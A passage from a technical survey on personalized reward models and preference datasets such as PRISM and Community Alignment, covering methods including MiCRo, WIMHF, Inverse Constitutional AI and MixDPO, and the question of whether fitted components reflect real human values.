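The middle column needs some caution because the mixture with fixed weights has the same score on each of the nine attributes whether the training data are listed as RPR or HelpSteer2, which looks like a copying error. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter base model, the fixed mixture scored 60.6% on RPR, slightly below the single function's 62.2%.

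Preference-700K is the most similar of the three to the large binary collections that developers already have, and MiCRo's lead there is 1 point. If the two methods disagreed on a tenth of the 699 comparisons in the RPR test set, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. MiCRo gained about 7 points each on clarity and user-friendliness but lost 6 on teaching quality.

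The small lead doesn't prove that pooled comparisons lack information about differing values. Linear heads may have missed that information, or the disagreement in the pool may concern matters that RPR doesn't test. The single reward function was apparently also helped by the context, which Shen and colleagues put at the start of each test prompt. A single function whose input includes what a user wants can already give different users different rankings, and a mixture has to improve on that.

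### Labels saved and labels moved

MiCRo used 250 labels for HelpSteer2 but still needed the dataset's attribute scores, because the first-stage comparisons came from those scores. The experiment shows that an algorithm can do without the attributes' names once the ratings exist, but not that comparisons from ordinary choices would have worked as well.

Each of these comparisons reflects a single attribute, whereas a real annotator makes one overall choice that may balance correctness against length. Shen and colleagues removed unanimous pairs, which requires attribute labels. The removal probably mattered less for HelpSteer2, where they list only 131 such pairs.

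The contexts made the HelpSteer2 test easier still. The team wrote one fixed sentence for each attribute and used it with every prompt, so the router had only five sentences to match to five heads. The simulated users always wanted more of the attribute, such as more elaborate language or more detail, and never a short or simple answer. RPR is a harder test because its contexts vary between prompts.

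Training on preference-700K would save more annotation, although some of its comparisons come from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which began as detailed ratings. The remaining work falls to the user, who has to state a relevant criterion whenever the prompt doesn't make it clear. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often leave their intent implicit, and suggest inferring it from earlier conversation or behavior. HyRe instead asks each user for labeled comparisons. Either way, providing the new information takes little effort for one person, but every user has to do it.

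### Tests on real users

No one seems to have independently replicated MiCRo, and the main benchmarks of personalized reward models don't include it. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, built from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. The benchmark includes only people with at least five comparisons, prompts that seemed suited to personalization, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed.

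Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *P-GenRM*, adding their own method. The table shows accuracy with 8-billion-parameter models. GPO (group preference optimization) predicts a person's or group's new choices from their earlier ones.

| Method | Arena, Ryan and colleagues | PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | Arena, Zhang and colleagues | PRISM, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
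| Single Bradley–Terry model | 68.3% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| P-GenRM | – | – | 72.7% | 65.3% |

The single model beat all three older personalized methods in both studies. It had more training data, because it used the unfiltered datasets, which include comparisons from people with too few answers for personalization. A developer training a single model would have the same advantage. Neither study included LoRe, which did well on PRISM in its creators' test.

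*PEBS* (2026) reports that a single 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 1,113 PRISM participants, predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. Any method meant to recover people's differing values from these data should at least beat that figure on the same split.

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess why a user made each choice, keep the guesses that help predict the user's other choices, and then write a description of the user. Adding descriptions and examples to a language-model judge's prompt improved accuracy by several points in some tests. Adding them to the trained single model changed accuracy by less than the margin of error, from 68.3% to 69.7% on Chatbot Arena and from 64.3% to 62.7% on PRISM.

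*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill, using 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of what that user wanted from the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the list and another to avoid it. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, but its accuracy did not exceed 75.9% in any of the three subject areas. PAL's accuracy was within two percentage points of chance. VPL did better than a single Bradley–Terry model in two areas, unlike in the tests on PersonalRewardBench.

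The users never compared these responses themselves, and PAL and VPL lacked the several comparisons per user that they were designed for. Most of the models received no information about the user, so their better-than-chance scores came from general preferences. The rejected responses were somewhat worse overall, with average helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

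P-GenRM gives a better idea of how much real users' stated wishes help to predict their choices. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 model predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the user. Adding the user's own description of how an AI should behave raised this to 64.2%. Combining that description with the user's ratings of what mattered to them and a description inferred from past choices gave 66.2%. These gains are small compared with those on RPR, where each context states what decides that comparison.

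P-GenRM also tests how well data from similar users can replace a user's own. It groups users into 50 clusters and can score a response using criteria inferred from a user's nearest neighbors. Accuracy on PRISM was 57.7% with eight neighbors' criteria alone and 65.3% with criteria from the user's own history. Combining 16 sets of criteria for the user with eight from neighbors gave the best result, 68.1%, but raising the number of neighbors to 16 lowered accuracy to 64.6%.

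## What the comparisons are able to express

Personalized reward models may do poorly on real users because of their methods, but the data could also be at fault. A mixture can represent only the differences that appear in its training comparisons. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(choice | prompt and responses).

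The prompts in a preference dataset determine which subjects come up, the responses determine which positions people can choose between, and the choices depend on who makes them. If every response to a question about grief is secular, the comparisons contain no evidence about who would have preferred a religious one, however many people take part.

### Who does the choosing

InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 contractors. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which supplied several of the tests above. Two of their samples roughly matched the UK and US populations on age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered other countries. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

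Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. Each then held about six conversations with language models from a pool of 21. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. Researchers can convert these ratings into binary comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as chosen. An identifier links each person's ratings to one another and to their survey answers.

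Kirk and colleagues used the data to simulate a small group choosing one model for everyone. When 100 White Americans chose, the average rating across the whole US sample appeared slightly higher than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-White participants were worse off. Average satisfaction can therefore fail to show the effect of leaving people out of the choice.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026).

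| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

For each comparison in Community Alignment, an annotator picks the best of four responses, which gives three binary comparisons. The dataset links each person's choices, offers more than two options and has many people judge the same responses, all features identified as useful in earlier sections. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. They were instructed to rely on their own opinions, not on what a company might value.

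Recruiting a representative group was difficult. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and everyone needed some English to read the instructions. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators, and only 8% of the US annotators had no education beyond secondary school. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it on education.

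### What people talk about

PRISM asked participants for two conversations on any subject, two on something connected to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. These instructions strongly affected what people discussed. Abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict were common in the controversial conversations, while recipes and travel were more common when people could talk about anything.

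Because participants wrote their own prompts, they rarely judged the same responses, though some asked about the same subjects. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when their prompts were essentially the same.

What people asked also varied with who they were. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region, and older people asked about elections more often than younger people. The prompt alone therefore gives a router a little information about who is asking.

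Community Alignment used the annotators' own prompts and a shared list, and the shared list let many people judge the same responses. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 wrote the shared prompts, which covered everyday uses such as travel planning and professional writing. Its instructions excluded politics, hate speech, misinformation, civil rights and health, so the dataset measures disagreement most precisely on everyday subjects. Annotators could bring up politics in their own prompts, but other people wouldn't usually have judged the same responses.

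### Responses that are too much alike

Zhang and colleagues illustrate how similar responses can hide a preference with the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model gives a religious answer 5% of the time, two independently sampled answers would include one of each kind only 9.5% of the time, and four would include both kinds 19% of the time, so most comparisons would provide no evidence about this preference.

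To see whether real models have this problem, the team ran a survey based on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

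The team prepared 60 everyday prompts with four responses each. For most prompts, two responses leaned toward opposite ends of one dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3's ordinary answer. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries, and each participant chose their favorite response to each of 20 prompts.

The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 21 models' own answers to the same prompts. People's scores varied widely on both dimensions, but in English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' minimum on both dimensions.

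That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch because it leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, as Americans did 61% of the time. The researchers excluded the ordinary answer because it usually leaned toward self-expression and would have given that side an extra option. But excluding it also removes evidence that people like what models already produce. When the researchers included these choices, scores shifted toward self-expression, though many people remained on the survival side.

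Chance also accounts for some of the spread in scores. An American participant would have judged about seven prompts on each dimension and chosen the ordinary answer on about four of them, leaving only about three choices to average. Someone who picked at random among the other responses would score below the midpoint 37% of the time. To measure how much of the spread reflects values, researchers would need to check whether each person leaned the same way on different prompts.

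There is better evidence that the models' answers are alike. When the team sampled four answers from the same model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values. *Artificial Hivemind* also found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. The survey included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of its generation, so current models may differ.

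### Asking for different answers

Developers usually sample each candidate response independently, so a secular first answer doesn't make a religious one more likely next. Zhang and colleagues recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt a model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets of four with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

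To test whether this makes preferences easier to learn, the team built three training datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first contained independent samples from Llama 3.3, the second contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third contained negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3. GPT-4o served as the annotator and always preferred the response closer to a chosen value. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged a model trained with DPO to be closer to that value than the original model was. A score of 50% means no change.

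| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Training toward traditional or survival values had almost no effect when the responses were independent samples from one model. Similar responses often tied on the target value, and the team broke ties at random, which made many of the labels noise. Using 21 models helped with these two values, but much less than asking one model for different answers.

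The table covers one training method and a model with 8 billion parameters. The team tried 32 combinations of value, training method and model size, and negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model toward survival values by putting examples in its prompt. When models were trained rather than just prompted, scores with negatively correlated samples ranged from 55% to 96%.

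The experiment shows that when responses are more varied, comparisons can reveal a value that independent sampling mostly hides. It doesn't show how much that value influences real people, because the simulated annotator judged responses only by that value. A person might choose a traditional answer because it was shorter. The team also acknowledges that it demonstrated the benefit only for these two dimensions.

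### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF (named after their paper's title), finds how paired responses differ and then tests which differences predict people's choices. No one has to name the attributes in advance.

WIMHF converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to describe data using a few features at a time. It has 32 features and uses about four of them to reconstruct each difference. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of that feature and negative if the second does.

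These features start without names, so GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses for which a feature's value is large and suggests a description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep it only if the smaller model's judgments correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. When the team replaced the autoencoder with PCA, the technique behind Decomposed Reward Models, only about five passed.

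The method hasn't yet used anyone's choices. The features describe measurable preferences, the differences on which a dataset could in principle reveal a preference. To find expressed preferences, those that actually predict choices, WIMHF fits a regression for each feature j:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ).

Here zⱼ is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, βⱼ and γ are fitted numbers. Without ℓ, a general preference for longer answers could look like a preference for something that long answers tend to contain. If βⱼ is 0.5, increasing the feature by one standard deviation raises a choice probability of 50% to 62%.

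A βⱼ near zero may mean that people are indifferent or that their opposite preferences canceled out. Either way, developers can see that the responses varied and that collecting linked comparisons might reveal a disagreement.

The features capture much of what makes choices predictable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, Movva and colleagues found that the features scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model. The features nearly matched the reward model on Chatbot Arena (0.70 against 0.72) but fell far behind on HH-RLHF (0.59 against 0.79). The autoencoder's input includes only the responses, so the features can miss whether an answer suits its prompt.

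The written explanations in Community Alignment provide another check. Annotators' explanations mentioned at least one feature active for that pair in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Neither test shows that a feature caused the choice.

### What seven datasets contain

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets: Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a collection of Reddit comments, and two others used to train language models. They removed questions with objectively correct answers and text in languages other than English, so their results for Community Alignment leave out two thirds of its comparisons.

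PRISM and Community Alignment used the same wording to invite conversations about values, but the model responses in PRISM varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to discuss the subject, while those in Community Alignment varied more in content. For example, some Community Alignment responses recommended luxury options and others budget ones, and some gave practical suggestions while others gave spiritual reflections. This is probably because PRISM sampled from its models independently, whereas Community Alignment prompted one model for responses that reflected diverse values.

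The table shows how some of these features changed a response's chance of being preferred, in percentage points and after accounting for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
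| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |

The researchers then had a language model label the same 12 features in five of the datasets, and some preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users liked an informal tone, which PRISM participants strongly disliked. Reddit users favored critical answers, while annotators in Community Alignment disliked them.

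Developers often combine such datasets to train a reward model. If they fitted a mixture model to the combined data, one component might favor jokes and another penalize them, but these components could simply correspond to Reddit and HH-RLHF. The same person might enjoy a joke on Reddit and dislike it in a serious conversation with a chatbot, so conflicts between datasets aren't reliable evidence of subgroups with different values.

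The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusals. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, the winning response often contained sexual or otherwise harmful material. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons with the largest values of this feature and retrained a reward model. The model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other subjects barely changed.

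An algorithm fitted to the original votes could correctly recover a component that prefers harmful answers. The preference is real, at least on this website, so better fitting wouldn't remove it. WIMHF lets developers find the comparisons responsible and decide whether to keep them.

### Turning choices into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to summarize choices as a short list of principles. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgments and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them.

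A language model takes one comparison at a time and generates principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests how well it predicts the recorded choices. The few that predict best form the constitution. The researchers test the constitution by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model's choices match the original ones.

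One test reversed every label in a set of ordinary human preferences, so that the worse response usually counted as the better one. With a constitution based on 324 comparisons, GPT-4o correctly predicted 61% of the reversed choices on new pairs, compared with 34% without it. The constitution had captured information that GPT-4o's default judgments didn't provide.

Findeis and colleagues also looked at two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. One group had rated the model Mistral 7B unusually highly, and the other had rated Llama 2 7B unusually poorly. The constitutions suggested that the first group liked concise answers and the second wanted more detail. The apparent cultural difference may therefore have been a difference in preferred length. But the constitutions came from only 30 and 80 comparisons, chosen because they showed the pattern, and the team tested them on the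 same data.

The two methods agree on some points. People chose the answer that put neutrality ahead of information in 58% of the relevant comparisons in PRISM, but in only 41% in Chatbot Arena. WIMHF likewise found that people favored a neutral tone in PRISM and disfavored cautious, noncommittal answers in Chatbot Arena.

Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from WIMHF with the top ten principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 made a statistically significant contribution to predicting choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not include the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena. Principles such as answering the question directly were usually broader than the features, and some predicted choices even after the researchers accounted for WIMHF's features.

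*Inverse Constitutional AI* derives its principles from explanations of choices, so it isn't designed to list differences that people ignored. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, so a readable list of principles doesn't solve the problem of identifiability.

### Differences in style and differences in value

Average effects don't show how much people disagree. Because Community Alignment links each annotator's comparisons, Movva and colleagues could estimate how each feature's effect varies between people. They assumed that individual effects follow a bell curve with mean βⱼ and standard deviation τⱼ. The table shows the five features with the largest τⱼ. The last column is an estimate, based on the bell curve, of how many annotators have the opposite preference from the average.

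| Feature of the response | Average effect, βⱼ | Variation between people, τⱼ | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

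Annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use prose or lists. The variance in their preferences was more than three times as large for this as for any other feature. Even so, learning each annotator's preference for prose from 16 conversations improved the prediction of their later choices by only about 1%.

The other features are harder to interpret. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one response urged them to rent clothes or shop secondhand to help the environment, and the annotator preferred a response about classic clothes. People who care about the environment might make the same choice because they hadn't asked about it. Most annotators who gave a political position were centrists or on the left, so general hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. Asking a model for diverse values may even cause this problem by producing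 answers that bring in values the question didn't call for.

Some of the disagreement probably does involve values. The effects of sustainability and of cultural and spiritual reflections varied with annotators' political orientation, and the preference for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority varied by country. But these tests show only that differences exist, not that they are large. The preference for lists also varied with age, education and gender, so an association with a demographic group isn't enough to show that a preference reflects a value.

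Current comparisons best support components that differ in format, length, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment could probably also support weaker distinctions involving tradition, spirituality and environmental concern, if developers can separate these from an answer's relevance. The datasets are much less suited to recovering opposing views on abortion or immigration. PRISM contains conversations about such subjects, but its responses differ mainly in whether and how they engage with them. Community Alignment's responses cover a wider range of positions, but the prompts that many participants have in common exclude politics. To learn about these disagreements, researchers would need many people to choose between answers that take different sides on the same contested question.

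## Whether a component stands for anyone's values

Suppose researchers ask many people to choose between religious and secular answers, and an algorithm fits a component that favors the religious ones. The component may represent the values of religious people, but several other things could also produce it, and a developer should respond to each differently.

### Six readings of one component

| Reading | What it would mean here | Evidence that would favor it |
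|---|---|---|
| A group of people | Religious people want religious answers | The same people choose them across many subjects |
| An attribute | The religious answers happened to be warmer | The preference disappears when the secular answers are just as warm |
| A type of situation | Most people want them when grieving but not when planning a trip | The same people switch when the subject changes |
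| One consideration within a person | Most people weigh faith against practical help | People hesitate, or say that both answers matter to them |
| Strength of preference | Everyone leans toward them, some more firmly than others | Nobody reliably chooses the secular answer |
| Noise | Nothing stable | The pattern disappears when the same people answer again |

Some earlier results fit the attribute and situation readings. MiCRo's heads separated the attributes rated in HelpSteer2, and the preference for jokes depended on the dataset.

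The attribute reading is hard to rule out because any two responses differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student wanted small classes, not a college that comes earlier in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry model lacks the background knowledge behind that assumption, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

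### Several orderings in one language model

Researchers often infer that there are several groups when a model with several components fits the data better. One way to test this inference is to fit a mixture to choices from a single source. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did this with seven open-weight language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

Each model compared every pair from a set of 50 items many times, while the team varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels. In two subjective tasks, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit (a dilemma from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars). In two factual tasks, they chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

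The researchers first checked whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. If so, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would allow, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

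Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry components, each with some chance of a random answer. The table shows the effective number of components, which is 1 when one component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
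| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

On average, the models needed more components for city populations (2.3) and half-lives (2.4) than for jokes (2.0), even though populations and half-lives don't depend on anyone's values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in the largest one, while Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call these persistent errors about particular items structured confusion.

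In most cases, a mixture of several components also predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single component did. The mixture helped most on moral dilemmas and on half-lives, which is a factual task. It helped little or not at all on city populations and jokes, even though many of the fits used two or more components.

The researchers suggest that a language model is a "parliament of thoughts" that absorbs the conflicting perspectives of the many people who wrote its training text. They attribute the extra components to plural values on subjective tasks and to confusion on factual ones. The fitted mixtures look the same in both cases, so this distinction comes only from the type of task. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the components and that correlated noise could produce similar results. The highest counts are also close to the limit of five,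 and in tests on synthetic data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

The same method split human answers to the moral dilemmas into three components. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, roughly reversed this, favoring doctors and executives. The third, with 15%, resembled neither.

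The 26% weight on the component that protects those with high status is a share of judgments, not of people, because the mixture draws a component afresh for each comparison. It could reflect a minority who always answer this way or a majority who sometimes do. Opposite preferences also cancel out in anonymous data. If the second component were the exact reverse of the first, the same answers could come from a population in which 33% of judgments protected the vulnerable, 52% were coin flips, 15% followed the third component, and nobody favored high status.

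### Differences in strength

Two people can agree about which response is better and still differ in how much they care. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, build a training method around this possibility. In ordinary DPO, the chance of preferring one response to another is σ(β × gap), where the gap compares how much training has raised the log-probability of each response. Every comparison has the same β. MixDPO instead draws β from a distribution and averages:

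P(a preferred to b) = average over β of σ(β × gap).

A large β represents a firm preference, and a β near zero represents an almost random choice. Training fits the distribution of β together with the policy. Imai and colleagues tried log-normal and gamma distributions, which allow only positive values.

The tests of MixDPO used two small language models and three datasets. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

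| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

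The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO throughout, though only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gains but fell 11 and 17 points behind DPO on HH-RLHF, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that MixDPO helps subgroups without aggregate tradeoffs. On PRISM with Pythia, both versions also widened the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses, with each demographic subgroup weighted equally. As with EM-DPO, wider gaps can reflect greater confidence without better predictions.

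Because β is never negative, MixDPO cannot represent two people who want opposite things. It has one ranking of responses, and people differ only in how closely they follow it. Imai and colleagues list as a limitation that the method models how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is.

Anonymous comparisons may not show which kind of disagreement is present. In the earlier example about car-free streets, the divided population made the same choices as the mostly indifferent one, whose members differ only in the strength of their preferences. A developer who assumed that people differ only in strength of preference would therefore fit the divided population's choices perfectly and miss all the opponents.

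Varied strength is also hard to tell apart from an unusual pattern of noise. Suppose half of the choices have a β of 0.5 and the other half a β of 3.5. When the gap is 1, 80% of choices go to the better response, just as they would if β were always about 1.37. When the gap is 2, 87% do under the mixture, compared with 94% under the single β. So varied strength makes the choice curve flatter than a logistic curve. Occasional large errors in the judgments of identical people would flatten it too.

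This complicates another of the paper's findings, that the learned spread of β measures how diverse a dataset is. The spread fell quickly on HH-RLHF and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, which fits what we know about who made the comparisons. But HH-RLHF contains the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Siththaranjan and colleagues detected, so the spread of β can be low even when a dataset reflects two criteria that often favor different responses.

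### Several priorities in one person

Mixture models usually treat disagreement as a difference between people, but a single person can also hold conflicting priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study what happens when researchers ask such a person to make a series of separate choices. They find two problems, the first of which arises even if the person answers without hesitation.

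Some priorities concern a pattern of decisions. Equal treatment, for instance, requires similar cases to be decided similarly, and proportionality requires each group to get a fair share overall. We can't tell what either requires in a single case without knowing how the others are decided.

One of their examples has two recipients, Ann and Ben (the names are added here), and two equally likely cases. In each case, a rule must give one item to one of them. Suppose a relative of Ann puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on favoring family. The best rule for this person gives the item to Ann in one case and to Ben in the other, and scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

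Suppose a researcher asks only about the first case, and whether Ann or Ben should get the item. Equality favors whichever of them doesn't get the other item. The researcher doesn't say who gets that one, so the two possibilities cancel, and the small preference for family decides the answer. The same thing happens in the second case, so a learner sees someone who always chooses Ann and infers a rule that gives her both items. That rule scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.

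Flanigan and Si prove that more comparisons of this kind would not help, because the person would give the same answers however much weight they put on equality, as long as they put some weight on family. An algorithm that groups people by their choices would put this egalitarian in the same component as people who care only about their relatives.

The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every possibility for the other cases. Someone who imagined that Ben would get the next item might answer differently. Researchers could also avoid the problem by asking people to compare complete allocations, such as one item each versus both items for Ann.

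The examples involve simple allocation decisions, but the same difficulty can arise with chatbots. Suppose someone is happy for a model to joke about politicians as long as it treats all parties alike. Asking them to choose between a joke and a refusal about one politician can't reveal that they want equal treatment. They would have to judge the model's answers about several politicians together.

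The second problem is inner conflict. Flanigan and Si reanalyzed interviews in which people decided who should receive a donated kidney. One participant, choosing between a patient with one dependent who would live 10 more years and a patient with no dependents who would live 20 more, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Of the 20 people interviewed, 18 showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. In a forced comparison, their choices would look as firm as any others.

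To estimate the error, the researchers simulated people with five priorities and used a Bradley–Terry learner to question them. When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or favored the option most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights reached 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

The resulting decisions were still good on average, losing 0.5% of the available value when undecided people flipped coins and 2.6% when they favored people like themselves. But the worst single decision lost 21% in the first case and 39% in the second. Favoring people like themselves would also create a consistent pattern among people who share a background, and a mixture could fit that pattern as if it were a group's values.

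### Answers made up on the spot

All these readings assume that a choice reflects something the person already thought. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where the same participant had rated the same, or nearly the same, exchange. In 136 of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant saw the prompt "Hello" and the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

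The researchers examined 44 pairs in which the prompt and response were identical but the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of the remaining five, four looked like mistakes and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

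These proportions describe only conflicting ratings, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The interface may also explain some of the conflicts. Participants often rated several models' answers to the same prompt together, and a plain greeting could deserve a lower score when shown beside a better one. Direct comparisons might be more stable than ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for responses that clearly differ in quality.

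Unstable answers may still be informative, which is one possible defense of the usual approach. If someone weighing real considerations chooses one response in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is a weak preference, which a Bradley–Terry model can represent. They object that the same model would also treat a non-attitude, or an answer that depends on the wording of the question, as a weak preference.

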